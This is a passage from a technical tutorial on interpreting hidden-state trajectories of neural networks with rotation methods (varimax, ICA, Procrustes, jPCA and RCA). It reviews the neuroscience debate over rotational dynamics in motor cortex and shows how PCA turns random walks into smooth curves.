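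Varimax is based on the assumption that whatever the axes represent involves few units. It fails in the example with x and z because the fourth powers of the loadings add up to 1 at every angle. All angles therefore score equally on the varimax criterion, and the angle that the software returns depends on its starting point or on rounding.

Varimax returns axes even when the data have no structure, and those axes can look convincing. If the analyst keeps as many components as there are units, P is a square orthogonal matrix, and choosing R = Pᵀ turns the loadings into the identity matrix. Every axis is then a single unit with a loading of 1. This is the simplest structure possible, and varimax can reach it on pure noise as easily as on data from a trained network. With fewer components the effect is weaker, but varimax always simplifies the loadings somewhat, even without structure in the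 data. A fair baseline is the value of V that varimax reaches on the same number of components from null data.

The result also depends on how many components the analyst rotates. When Hannachi and colleagues rotated three components of winter air pressure over the Northern Hemisphere, they obtained two familiar large-scale patterns. As they included more components, smaller, more local patterns replaced these. Weighting each component by the square root of its eigenvalue before the rotation made the leading patterns stable, but not the later ones. Hannachi and colleagues also mention a list of more than ten other simplicity criteria, so labeling the axes "rotated components" in a caption doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce them.

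One can also apply varimax to the scores to find axes on which most states are near zero and a few are far from it. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) rotate the scores and the loadings separately. The two rotations need not agree, because an axis that involves few units doesn't necessarily involve few states.

### Independent component analysis

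PCA uses only the variances and covariances of the units, which can be the same for very different clouds of points. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets, one of them a line drawing of a dinosaur, that have the same principal components. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the rest of the distribution. It assumes that the states are weighted sums of statistically independent signals, at most one of which has a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The usual procedure scales the component scores to equal variance and then rotates them until their distributions are as far from normal as possible. The resulting directions in the original state space need not be perpendicular.

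One measure of the distance from normal is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred score divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a signal that is mostly near zero with occasional large values. If x and z are independent, with variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ, then a mixture ax + bz with a² + b² = 1 has kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(a⁴ + b⁴)

The factor a⁴ + b⁴ is 1 when the axis lines up with one signal and 1/2 at 45 degrees. Suppose x and z are each zero on eight steps out of nine and otherwise equally likely to be 3 or −3, so each has a kurtosis of 9. The two principal components in the earlier example, which are at 45 degrees to the signals, each have a kurtosis of 6. Turning the scaled scores until the kurtosis peaks therefore recovers x and z.

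The same formula shows when varimax on scores fails. Varimax also maximises fourth powers, so if κ is below 3, its maximum is at 45 degrees, where the signals are most mixed. For example, if a network stores two independent bits, each as +1 or −1 along its own direction, its states sit at the four corners of a square and each bit has a kurtosis of 1. Varimax on the scores then returns the diagonals of the square as axes. The result looks sparse because every state is exactly zero on one of the two axes, but each axis mixes both bits. Versions of ICA that maximise the departure of kurtosis from 3, in either direction, recover the separate bits.

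When the data has no real structure, ICA tends to produce spikes. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that this happens when there are too few samples or a lot of noise. For example, a single prompt passing through 12 layers gives twelve states that span eleven dimensions, so for every layer there is a direction along which the other eleven states have the same score and that layer's state has a different one. The scores along that direction have a kurtosis of about 10, whatever the states are. Särelä and Vigário found a worse problem in data whose slow fluctuations are stronger than its fast ones, where ICA produces smooth bumps instead of spikes. They argue that strict ICA can't solve this. Most trajectories are smooth, so a component that rises and falls once during a run may be an artifact of ICA.

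Massive activations in language models are a further hazard. If one token in 128 sits far from all the others, scores on the axis that separates it have a kurtosis of about 126. Any method that favors high kurtosis will find this axis first. The axis would reappear in new data, but it only marks the outlying tokens.

### Rotating towards a readout or a task variable

A more direct approach is to align the first axis with a quantity of interest, such as the network's output, regardless of the shape of the cloud. If w is the vector of readout weights, Pᵀw gives the coordinates of the readout direction within the component subspace. This vector, scaled to length 1, becomes the first new axis, and the other axes can be any directions perpendicular to it and to each other. Position along the first axis is proportional to the part of the output that comes from the kept components. For a task variable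 that isn't an output, such as the amount of evidence so far, the analyst can regress the variable on the scores and use the vector of coefficients in place of Pᵀw.

Here the axis has a clear meaning by construction. This assumes that the relation is linear and that enough of the direction lies inside the subspace to be worth plotting. The squared length of Pᵀw divided by that of w gives the fraction inside the subspace. In a network of 1,000 units, a random readout would have only about 0.2 per cent of its squared length in a given plane, yet the rescaled axis would look as good as any other. The plot should therefore include this percentage.

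A regression can also fit noise. With 10 components and 50 independent states, it explains about 20 per cent of the variance of a random variable on average. Measuring the fit on new runs removes this error. The directions of two task variables are usually not perpendicular. Forcing them to be perpendicular preserves the first direction and keeps only the part of the second that is perpendicular to it. The order can change the picture, so both orders are worth trying.

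### Aligning two networks

Two networks trained from different random starting weights have different hidden units, so their component axes don't match even if their trajectories have the same shape. Procrustes alignment rotates one network's scores, Z₂, onto the other's, Z₁, using the orthogonal matrix R that minimises the sum of squared differences between Z₁ and Z₂R. If the singular value decomposition of Z₂ᵀZ₁ is LSMᵀ, then R = LMᵀ.

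The method assumes that matching rows mean the same thing in both networks, such as the same step on the same input, and that the two shapes differ only by a rotation or reflection. It does not show what the axes mean in either network, so if the analyst misinterprets an axis in the first, the alignment carries the mistake over to the second.

Unrelated states can align well when there are few of them. A dozen random points in a space of 768 dimensions are all about equally far apart, so any two such sets have nearly the same shape. With all eleven components kept, the best rotation leaves a mismatch of about 1 per cent of the variance. Fitting R on some inputs and measuring the mismatch on others reveals this false alignment, because a rotation fitted to random points generally won't match new ones. Another check is to shuffle the rows of one network before aligning. If the states are random,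 the shuffled rows fit as well as the original ones.

### The dispute over rotated axes

Psychologists have argued about rotation since the 1930s, when Louis Thurstone used it to find separate mental abilities in test results. Rohe and Zeng give the example of an exam whose results lie close to a plane. After one rotation, the two axes might look like linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. After a further turn of 45 degrees, one axis would represent general ability and the other a leaning towards words or numbers. Both descriptions reproduce the exam results equally well, so critics concluded that naming an axis treats a convention as something real. In 1956 the statisticians Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the underlying factors are normally distributed. Rohe and Zeng also quote Cosma Shalizi, who later asked how the factors could be interpreted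 at all.

For normal data, the objection is correct. Two independent normal signals of variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(x² + z²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud is therefore round, and rotating it has no measurable effect, even with infinite data. In the kurtosis formula, κ is 3, so the angle drops out. Unequal variances do single out the principal axes, but as the example with x + z and x − z shows, those axes need not line up with the signals.

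Rohe and Zeng reply that the objection holds only if the underlying factors are normal. By Maxwell's theorem, the normal distribution is the only one whose independent coordinates look the same after every rotation. If the factors are independent and not normal, the data therefore contain information about the right rotation. They prove that varimax on the scores recovers the factors, up to order and sign, when the factors are independent and all have a kurtosis above 3. They also prove that any variable that is exactly zero more than five sixths of the time meets the kurtosis condition. On this view, Thurstone's preference for sparse axes was statistically sound, although Thurstone did not justify it that way. Later work has built on the result. For example, *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) adopts the same condition for a method that finds the axes one at a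 time.

I think the reply shows that rotated axes can mean something, but its conditions are hard for hidden states to meet. The signals in a trajectory are often dependent. For example, if a network accumulates evidence and also tracks elapsed time, both signals tend to be far from their starting values late in a run. A circle travelled at constant speed also fails the conditions. Each coordinate has a kurtosis of 1.5, so the data are far from normal, but every rotation still looks the same, which is possible only because the two coordinates are dependent.

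The method also needs a lot of data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved that the number of independent samples must grow roughly as the square of the number of factors. This means on the order of 100 samples for 10 factors and 10,000 for 100 factors. The number their proof requires rises further as the kurtosis approaches 3. Correlated steps are equivalent to fewer independent samples, as with North's rule.

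Thurstone's check, which is still useful, is to plot every pair of rotated axes and look for radial streaks, which are lines of points running out from the centre with few points between the lines. If the points fill a disc evenly instead, Thurstone wrote, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found radial streaks in the word counts of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax lined them up with the axes. They had first removed 12 of the leading 50 components because a few outlying articles dominated them, which is a sensible precaution for language models too.

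A streak that passes every check shows only that the axis is a feature of the data. The analyst still chooses the axis's name, and the checks don't show whether the network uses it.

### Why the neuron axes can be special

The way a neural network computes may give another reason to prefer certain axes. In the recurrent update h(t+1) = f(Wh(t) + Ux(t)), suppose first that f leaves its argument unchanged. For any orthogonal matrix O, we can then replace every state h by Oh, W by OWOᵀ, U by OU and the readout matrix R by ROᵀ without changing the outputs. Individual units therefore have no special role in such a network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes this argument for a network with two linear layers, where the second layer can undo any rotation of the first.

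A function that acts on each unit separately breaks the symmetry. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the state by 45 degrees anticlockwise, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). If we rotate clockwise first instead, we get (0, 0). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, and reports that adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a small model makes its weights directly interpretable, unit by unit.

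Some changes to the hidden activity still leave a network's outputs unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They all reduce to adding, duplicating or scaling the responses of units, or undoing one of these, so general rotations are not included. But the permitted changes can alter a PCA drastically. Copying a unit and halving the readout weights of both copies doubles that unit's contribution to the variance, and with enough copies PC1 will mostly reflect that unit. Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute exactly the same function, although the similarities between hidden states in one network are almost uncorrelated with those in another. The nonlinearity therefore makes the neuron axes special but doesn't fix how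 much variance lies along them.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the nonlinearity causes states to line up with particular axes. It trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using nonlinearities that act along chosen directions instead of along the units. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. The states showed no clustering before training. After training, they clustered around the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the units. The layer under study had no nonlinearity directly before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, although only in small networks.

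Separately trained networks also have similar axes to some extent. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts, gradually rotating the axes of one network in each pair. Individual units matched best with the original axes, and the match declined as the rotation increased. Procrustes alignment could not have detected this, because rotating one network's axes beforehand does not change its result. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* concludes that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for the same accuracy.

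*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the axes of a transformer's residual stream are not arbitrary, although in theory they should be, because no function acts on each of its units separately. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. A small language model trained with plain gradient descent, which has no such adjustment, showed no special axes.

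Where the units are special, varimax on the loadings has a better justification than tidiness, because an axis that involves few units is close to the directions in which the network computes. But rotation can only produce axes inside the component subspace. The sum of a unit's squared loadings over the kept components is the share of its axis that lies in the subspace. Over all units, these shares add up to the number of components, so with 6 components and 1,000 units the average share is 0.6 per cent. Most unit axes are then almost perpendicular to the subspace, and the analyst needs the full state matrix to study them.

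## Looking for rotation in time with jPCA

jPCA rotates the axes of the component subspace to find the plane in which the states turn most strongly over time. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, introduced it to study how the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, produces a reach. Other researchers have since applied it to many brain areas and to trained networks, and they disagree about what the loops mean.

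### The procedure

Unlike PCA, jPCA uses the order of the states. The usual steps are:

1. Average the repeated runs of each condition, after aligning them on an event such as the start of a movement. A network without noise needs no averaging.
2. Normalise each unit, usually by dividing its activity by its range plus a constant. With a constant of 5 spikes per second, a neuron whose rate varies by 95 ends up with a range of 0.95, and one whose rate varies by 5 ends up with 0.5. Very active neurons then dominate less, but weak ones still count for less than strong ones.
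3. At every time step, subtract each unit's mean across conditions.
4. Stack the conditions into one state matrix, run PCA and keep about six components.
5. Estimate the rate of change ẋ of the scores x from the differences between successive steps, without crossing from one condition to the next.
6. Among the matrices that satisfy Mᵀ = −M, which are called skew-symmetric, find the one for which Mx comes closest to ẋ in the least-squares sense.
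7. Compute the eigenvectors of M, which come in pairs, and plot the scores in the plane of the pair with the largest eigenvalues.

With six components there are three such planes. Like any rotation of the kept components, they can't show a pattern that the PCA step has discarded. The first plane has the fastest fitted rotation, but not necessarily the most variance. The standard software also orients each plane so that the net rotation is anticlockwise, so the direction itself is uninformative, but whether many conditions share it still matters.

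### Why a skew-symmetric matrix describes rotation

In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has the rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), so the equation ẋ = Mx becomes

ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁

The velocity is the state rotated by 90 degrees and multiplied by ω. A point with this velocity moves around a circle at ω radians per unit of time.

The same holds in more dimensions. The product xᵀMx is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xᵀMᵀx. Since Mᵀ = −M, it also equals its own negative and must be zero. The velocity Mx is therefore always at right angles to the state x, and the distance from the centre never changes. The eigenvalues of M are zero or come in pairs ±iω, and each pair has its own plane, in which the state circles at angular speed ω. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, make the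 same argument from the solution x(t) = e^(Mt) x(0), in which e^(Mt) is an orthogonal matrix and so preserves lengths.

A skew-symmetric matrix cannot produce growth, decay or movement along a line. But the least-squares fit returns such a matrix for any data, so the analyst has to check how well it fits.

### The fit ratio

The usual measure is the share of the variance of ẋ that the best-fitting skew-symmetric matrix explains, divided by the share that the best-fitting matrix of any kind explains. This ratio lies between 0 and 1.

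The four-state loop from the first section has scores (−10, 0), (0, 5), (10, 0) and (0, −5). If we take the rate of change at each state as half the difference between the next state and the previous one, the rates are (0, 5), (10, 0), (0, −5) and (−10, 0). The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−0.5, 0) reproduces them exactly. The best skew-symmetric matrix has rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0), and it predicts (0, 8) at the first state and (4, 0) at the second. It explains 64 per cent of the variance, so the ratio is 0.64. The ratio is below 1, even though the states go round the centre regularly, because the loop is twice as long as it is wide and a skew-symmetric matrix allows only circles.

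Fitting the skew-symmetric matrix directly also matters. Fitting an unconstrained matrix M and keeping only its skew-symmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, would give 1.25 instead of 0.8 and explain only 44 per cent.

A high ratio can mislead in two ways. First, both fits may be poor. If the skew-symmetric matrix explains 9 per cent of the variance and the unconstrained one 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.9, but neither describes the motion well. Reporting both percentages shows when this happens. Second, the ratio depends on whether the trajectory returns to its starting point. For any two scores, the sum of ẋᵢxⱼ + xᵢẋⱼ over time is the change in the product xᵢxⱼ from start to end. If the state ends where it began, this sum is zero for every pair, so the matrix Σẋxᵀ is skew-symmetric. If the components also have equal variance, the best unconstrained matrix is itself skew-symmetric and the ratio is exactly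 1, provided the fit explains some of the variance. A lopsided loop travelled at uneven speed would then get the same ratio as a circle travelled at constant speed.

### Rotation during reaching

Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys that prepared a reach, waited for a signal and then moved. Single electrodes provided recordings of 469 single neurons, and implanted arrays provided 364 more recordings, some of which mixed several neurons. The recordings formed nine datasets, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach. They ran jPCA on 200 milliseconds of averaged activity, starting when preparatory activity gave way to movement activity.

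In every dataset the states turned in the same direction for all reaches, including reaches in opposite directions. The first plane held 28 per cent of the total variance on average, nearly as much as PC2 and PC3 together (29 per cent). Two or three planes with different speeds held 50 to 70 per cent. The skew-symmetric matrix fitted the rates of change almost as well as the unconstrained one. In two monkeys the fitted speeds were between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second, so a state would turn by roughly 100 to 155 degrees in the 200 milliseconds. The plots therefore show only part of a turn, although Churchland and colleagues report that the oscillation lasts 1 to 1.5 cycles.

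They contrasted two views of the motor cortex. In the older view, each neuron's activity represents features of the movement, such as hand velocity. In the view they favoured, preparatory activity sets the starting state of a dynamical system, which then evolves by its own rules and generates the movement. To test the older view, they simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, and others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. They applied jPCA to both simulations and to recordings of muscle activity, and found no consistent rotation in any of them.

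In both monkeys tested with reaches at different speeds, the fitted rotation was slightly slower for fast reaches than for slow ones (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one, 12.2 against 13.5 in the other), and the loops were larger. This is hard to explain by velocity tuning alone, which predicts that activity should unfold faster during faster reaches. But a fixed order of firing with larger responses would explain it as well as a dynamical system does.

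Churchland and colleagues also showed that two rotations of fixed frequency, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one dataset, could sum to the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Because each kind of reach had its own amplitudes and phases, the fit shows only that rotations could drive the muscle. They concluded that the motor cortex is probably "an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics", but left open which circuits produce the dynamics.

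### Rotation from neurons with different delays

The simulated neurons in that comparison all had the same delay relative to the hand. Real neurons' delays vary, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in earlier recordings. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) therefore simulated 200 velocity-tuned neurons during reaches in 13 directions and gave each neuron its own delay. The neurons were not connected, and no neuron's activity depended on any earlier activity.

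jPCA nevertheless found clear rotation. With delays that had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, the fit ratio over all three planes was 0.79. Data from one of Churchland's monkeys gave 0.77. The rotation grew rapidly once the delays varied by more than the width of each neuron's burst of activity. When the neurons were also sensitive to position, acceleration and jerk, the ratio was 0.89.

The ratios for the simulation and the monkey are not strictly comparable, because the simulated data covered the whole burst of activity, from its rise to its return near the starting level, while the monkey data covered a fixed 200 milliseconds. A return near the starting level favours a skew-symmetric fit. But the simulation still shows that a high ratio and neat-looking loops don't require a dynamical system.

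One control is to shuffle the conditions separately for each neuron, so that a neuron's response to a leftward reach might be labelled as its response to a rightward one. Michaels and colleagues found that this destroyed the rotation both in their tuned neurons and in a simulation of the dynamical view, so the control couldn't distinguish the two. Shuffling also changes the covariance between neurons, and therefore the components that jPCA starts from, which alone may be enough to remove the rotation.

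Their alternative, the covariance-matched permutation test, starts with the same shuffle. It then swaps pairs of conditions within randomly chosen neurons, keeping a swap only if it brings the covariance between neurons closer to the original, until the match reaches 95 per cent. Each neuron keeps its own responses and delay. With 1,000 such shuffles, the rotation returned in the tuned neurons (p = 0.71), so it didn't depend on which response belonged to which reach, whereas the rotation in the simulated dynamical system and the monkey data did (p < 0.001 for both).

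This is better evidence for the dynamical view than the loops themselves, because the test keeps the delays that produced the false positive. In subsets of the monkey data, a significant result generally required more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions. Michaels and colleagues also point out that the test can miss real dynamics. If every condition started at the same phase of the cycle, shuffling the conditions would make little difference.

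### Rotation from the order of firing

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, came to a more sceptical conclusion from one of Churchland's own datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their average response peaked and found a wave of activity running through the population in roughly the same order in every condition. They then divided the neurons into early, intermediate and late groups and plotted each group's average activity on its own axis. The curves resembled the jPCA loops, although the plot used no PCA or fitted matrix.

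If one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. Any consistent delay between neurons bends the trajectory in a similar way, whatever its cause. Lebedev and colleagues note that even neurons from different monkeys, combined into one dataset, would produce rotation if they peaked at different times.

They also shuffled the conditions for each neuron. The trajectories on the first three PCs stayed curved, because each neuron still peaked at about its usual time. jPCA returned only noise, but the circles came back when they either delayed half of the conditions by 100 milliseconds or did not subtract the mean across conditions.

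Subtracting the mean across conditions explains these results. After the shuffle, the population's response is nearly the same in every condition, so the subtraction removes almost everything. Delaying half the conditions creates a difference between early and late waves, which survives the subtraction. The experiment therefore shows that jPCA can turn a sequence into circles, but not that the shared sequence produced the circles in the original data. The original data produced circles after the subtraction and without any artificial delay, so the part of the activity that differs between conditions must rotate too.

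Lebedev and colleagues object to the subtraction itself, on the grounds that the equation ẋ = Mx should apply to the real activity. There is a case in which the subtraction is legitimate. Suppose every condition c follows ẋ_c = Mx_c + u, with the same matrix M and the same changing input u. The mean across conditions then follows the same equation, and subtracting one from the other gives

d(x_c − x̄)/dt = M(x_c − x̄)

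The shared input drops out and M remains. This doesn't work if the input or M differs between conditions, or if the system is strongly nonlinear, and an analyst can rarely rule these out in advance.

Subtracting the mean across conditions can also make the conditions appear to agree on a direction of rotation. With only two conditions, each trajectory becomes the other's mirror image through the centre, so both must turn the same way. Agreement among 108 conditions is much more informative, although their trajectories must still average to zero at every step.

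Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the same recordings into a figure of eight. A regression trained on half of the conditions reproduced the shape in the other half, though nobody would conclude from this that the motor cortex computes figures of eight. The comparison is a little unfair to jPCA, because the regression had a target shape to match and could use all the neurons, whereas jPCA is limited to planes within six components. But it shows that a shape can hold up in new conditions without revealing a mechanism.

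### The travelling-wave account

Kuzmina and colleagues extend the idea of a sequence to a general model in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response and the peak moves at a steady speed from one neuron to the next. They show mathematically that such a wave produces an almost exactly skew-symmetric relation between the neurons' activity and its rate of change, which is what jPCA looks for. The rotation disappears if all the neurons peak at the same time.

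This seems to conflict with Lebedev's simulations, in which jPCA found only noise in a plain wave. The difference is probably that Lebedev and colleagues gave every neuron a separate random amplitude in every condition, while Kuzmina and colleagues scaled the whole wave up or down from one condition to the next. Subtracting the mean then leaves a scaled copy of the wave in each condition, and all the copies turn in the same direction. A fixed sequence that is stronger for some movements than for others is enough to produce consistent loops after the standard preparation. With such a sequence, all the starting states would lie on one line through the centre of the plot, so a wide spread of starting phases would be evidence against this simplest explanation.

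Kuzmina and colleagues examined 59 recordings from five experiments and found that the wave model fitted all the datasets well. They conclude that a travelling wave is sufficient for rotation but not necessary. Some recordings showed little or no consistent rotation across conditions, so a wave does not guarantee such rotation. A related concern, discussed in the next section, is that PCA tends to produce oscillating components from any smooth data.

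A wave and a dynamical system can also both be present, because the wave describes when each neuron fires and a dynamical system would be one explanation of why. Recurrent connections could pass activity from each group of neurons to the next, or a signal from elsewhere could reach the groups at different times. You can't tell which from the order of firing alone.

### Stricter surrogate data

In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham addressed the broader worry that a pattern across a population might be a by-product of simpler, already known features. Earlier shuffles, as Kuzmina and colleagues recount, had destroyed features of the data that a fair comparison should keep. Elsayed and Cunningham generated surrogate data that keep the means and covariances of the real recordings across neurons, time steps and conditions. One version is otherwise as random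 as possible. Dynamical structure was stronger in the motor cortex recordings than in the surrogates.

Unlike the simple shuffles, these surrogates have activity that is smooth over time, correlated across neurons and similar across conditions. The result therefore counters the suggestion that these three features alone produce the structure.

Scoring higher than the surrogates doesn't rule out a sequence, however. The surrogates preserve how similar any two neurons are and how similar any two moments are, but not which neuron leads which. In the maximally random version, neuron A is on average as likely to lead neuron B as to follow it. A travelling wave whose strength varies between conditions should therefore also score higher than the surrogates, whatever produced it. Michaels and colleagues' test is more relevant to this alternative because it keeps each neuron's timing.

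*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* tests the dynamical view without looking for rotation. It treats recordings as a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times, and tests whether the data are described more simply by a few basic patterns across neurons or by a few across conditions. In idealised linear models, responses that follow external variables are simplest across neurons, and responses that follow internal dynamics are simplest across conditions. All the visual cortex datasets were simplest across neurons, and all the motor cortex datasets were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced the motor cortex result. This makes the case for dynamics less dependent on jPCA, but it provides little evidence about whether the dynamics are rotational.

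### Trained networks that rotate

Trained networks are useful here because their connections are known. Michaels and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 200 units to produce the velocities of reaches in 13 directions. jPCA gave a fit ratio of 0.74, and the rotation passed their permutation test. They had not programmed the network to rotate, but the training penalised high activity, large input and output weights, and complicated trajectories, and any of these penalties may have favoured simple loops.

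The same network also looked as if it represented velocity. A standard velocity-tuning model explained 63 per cent of the variance of a typical unit, and the best fits assigned the units a wide range of delays, although the network had no fixed delays. Since tuned neurons with delays can also look like a rotating dynamical system, a good fit to either description is weak evidence against the other.

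In *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the activity of a network that learned to control movement by trial and error also rotated. The rotation had the same frequency for all targets, but its starting phase and amplitude depended on the target, as in Churchland's model.

Rotation also appears in networks that don't control movement. The network in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* was trained to store a cue and then classify a stimulus by either its colour or its motion. Its units fired in sequence only after training. The trained connections from earlier-peaking units to later-peaking ones were stronger than those in the opposite direction. The paper calls the rotation a by-product of the sequence, in agreement with Lebedev. But the recurrent connections in this network seem to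 produce the sequence, so the rotation indirectly reflects the network's dynamics.

Rotation doesn't require recurrent connections either. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes monkeys that had to correct their posture after a sudden load moved the arm. Rotation appeared in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. It also appeared in networks trained on a similar task, even without recurrent connections among their units. Signals can still loop from such a network to the arm and back, so a rotating state doesn't show that the network sustains the rotation alone.

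Claims about what jPCA detects therefore need careful wording. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019) applied jPCA to neural recordings from two people with paralysis and found rotation while they spoke. Their paper, *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, states that the method does not spuriously find structure that is absent. That is a reasonable claim about the geometry of the trajectories, but the tuned neurons with delays produced rotational geometry even though they had no rotational dynamics.

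### A brain-wide study from 2026

jPCA looks only at the leading components and usually at averaged runs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, propose a method without either restriction, called rotational component analysis (RCA). For any plane, they compute the angular current, x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁, with x measured from the centre. Its sign gives the direction of rotation. In the four-state loop it is −50 at every state, and the minus sign means clockwise. RCA searches for the plane in which the square of the average current is largest relative to the current's variance, so a small but steady rotation can beat a large, irregular one.

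RCA and jPCA both found loops in averaged activity from a reaching monkey. The researchers then fitted both methods to 2,295 single trials. For one kind of reach, they divided the average amount of rotation by its variation across trials, which gave 0.89 for RCA and 0.05 for jPCA. In a human participant, the figures were 1.90 and 0.98. RCA has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises a closely related quantity, but the monkey result still shows how much jPCA can depend on averaging.

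Behaviour provides a more independent test. In 25 mice, Chen and colleagues fitted RCA to activity across the cortex at rest, then tested whether the position in that plane when a tone sounded predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. They scaled both axes to unit variance and measured how steeply the probability of a response changed across the plane. This gradient was 0.151 for the RCA plane, 0.078 for the jPCA plane and 0.050 for the plane of the first two principal components. The RCA gradient was near the very top of the range for 2,000 random planes, although the RCA plane held only 0.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 87 per cent for the PCA plane.

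They repeated the analysis on a recurrent network of 64 units, trained to respond to a cue at a random time. They found the planes from the network's activity without a cue, and measured how the strength of its response varied across each plane:

| Plane | Gradient in mice | Gradient in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.151 | 0.268 |
| jPCA | 0.078 | 0.255 |
| PCA | 0.050 | 0.254 |

The RCA gradient in the network exceeded those of all 1,000 random planes, but ordinary PCA, which doesn't look for rotation, did almost as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network is low-dimensional because its task is simple, so the methods may converge on the same plane. The comparison with random planes therefore shows that the plane is closely related to the response, but not that rotation is the reason. The case for looking specifically for rotation is stronger in the mice, where the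 three methods gave clearly different gradients.

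## Curves that smooth or random data produce

When a random walk takes place in a space with many dimensions, PC1 shows steady progress from start to finish and PC2 shows a trip out and back, even though every step goes in a new random direction. These curves arise only because each state is close to the one before, whereas the loops in the last section reflected a consistent order of firing. Consecutive states are also close together in most hidden-state trajectories.

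### A walk in three steps

Suppose a network has three units, all at zero, and at each step one more unit switches to 1 and stays there. The three steps are at right angles, so no step continues or reverses an earlier one. The components of the four states have loadings of (0.5, 0.71, 0.5), (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (−0.5, 0.71, −0.5), which give these scores:

| State | Activations | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
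|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(0) | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| h(1) | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| h(2) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| h(3) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

PC1 explains 68 per cent of the variance, PC2 explains 20 per cent and PC3 explains 12 per cent. On a plot of the first two components, the points form a U. Every unit in this network switches on once and stays on, so nothing dips in the middle of the run and recovers, although the U might lead an analyst to conclude that one quantity does this while another builds up.

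### The spectrum of a random walk

Random steps in a high-dimensional space behave almost like the three steps above. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01, so the steps are nearly at right angles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk. They were interested in the path of a network's weights during training, but the calculation applies to any trajectory of the form

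x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

where the steps ξ(t) are independent and average to zero.

The calculation is easiest with the Gram matrix, K = XcXcᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of centred states. K has one row and one column per time step, so its eigenvectors are time courses. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the covariance matrix multiplied by n. If uₖ is the k-th eigenvector, with eigenvalue λₖ, the scores on PC k are √λₖ uₖ, so the eigenvectors determine the shape of every plot.

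Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find them with an approximation for long walks, but we can also find them directly. Let D be the matrix that turns a list of n values into its n − 1 successive differences. Applied to the centred states, D gives the steps of the walk. If the steps have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then DKDᵀ is the identity matrix, so K is the inverse of DᵀD for lists that add up to zero. K and DᵀD therefore have the same eigenvectors.

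Away from the two ends, DᵀD replaces each value in a list by twice that value minus its two neighbours. For a cosine, this gives

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t−1)) − cos(θ(t+1)) = (2 − 2cos θ) cos(θt)

so a cosine comes back as a multiple of itself, which makes it an eigenvector. The first and last values have only one neighbour, and the pattern holds there only if the cosine is level at both ends. This restricts θ to πk/n and shifts the cosine by half a step:

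uₖ(t) ∝ cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1

The eigenvalues of K are the inverses of those of DᵀD:

λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/n))

With n = 4, these are 1.71, 0.5 and 0.29, which give the percentages in the example.

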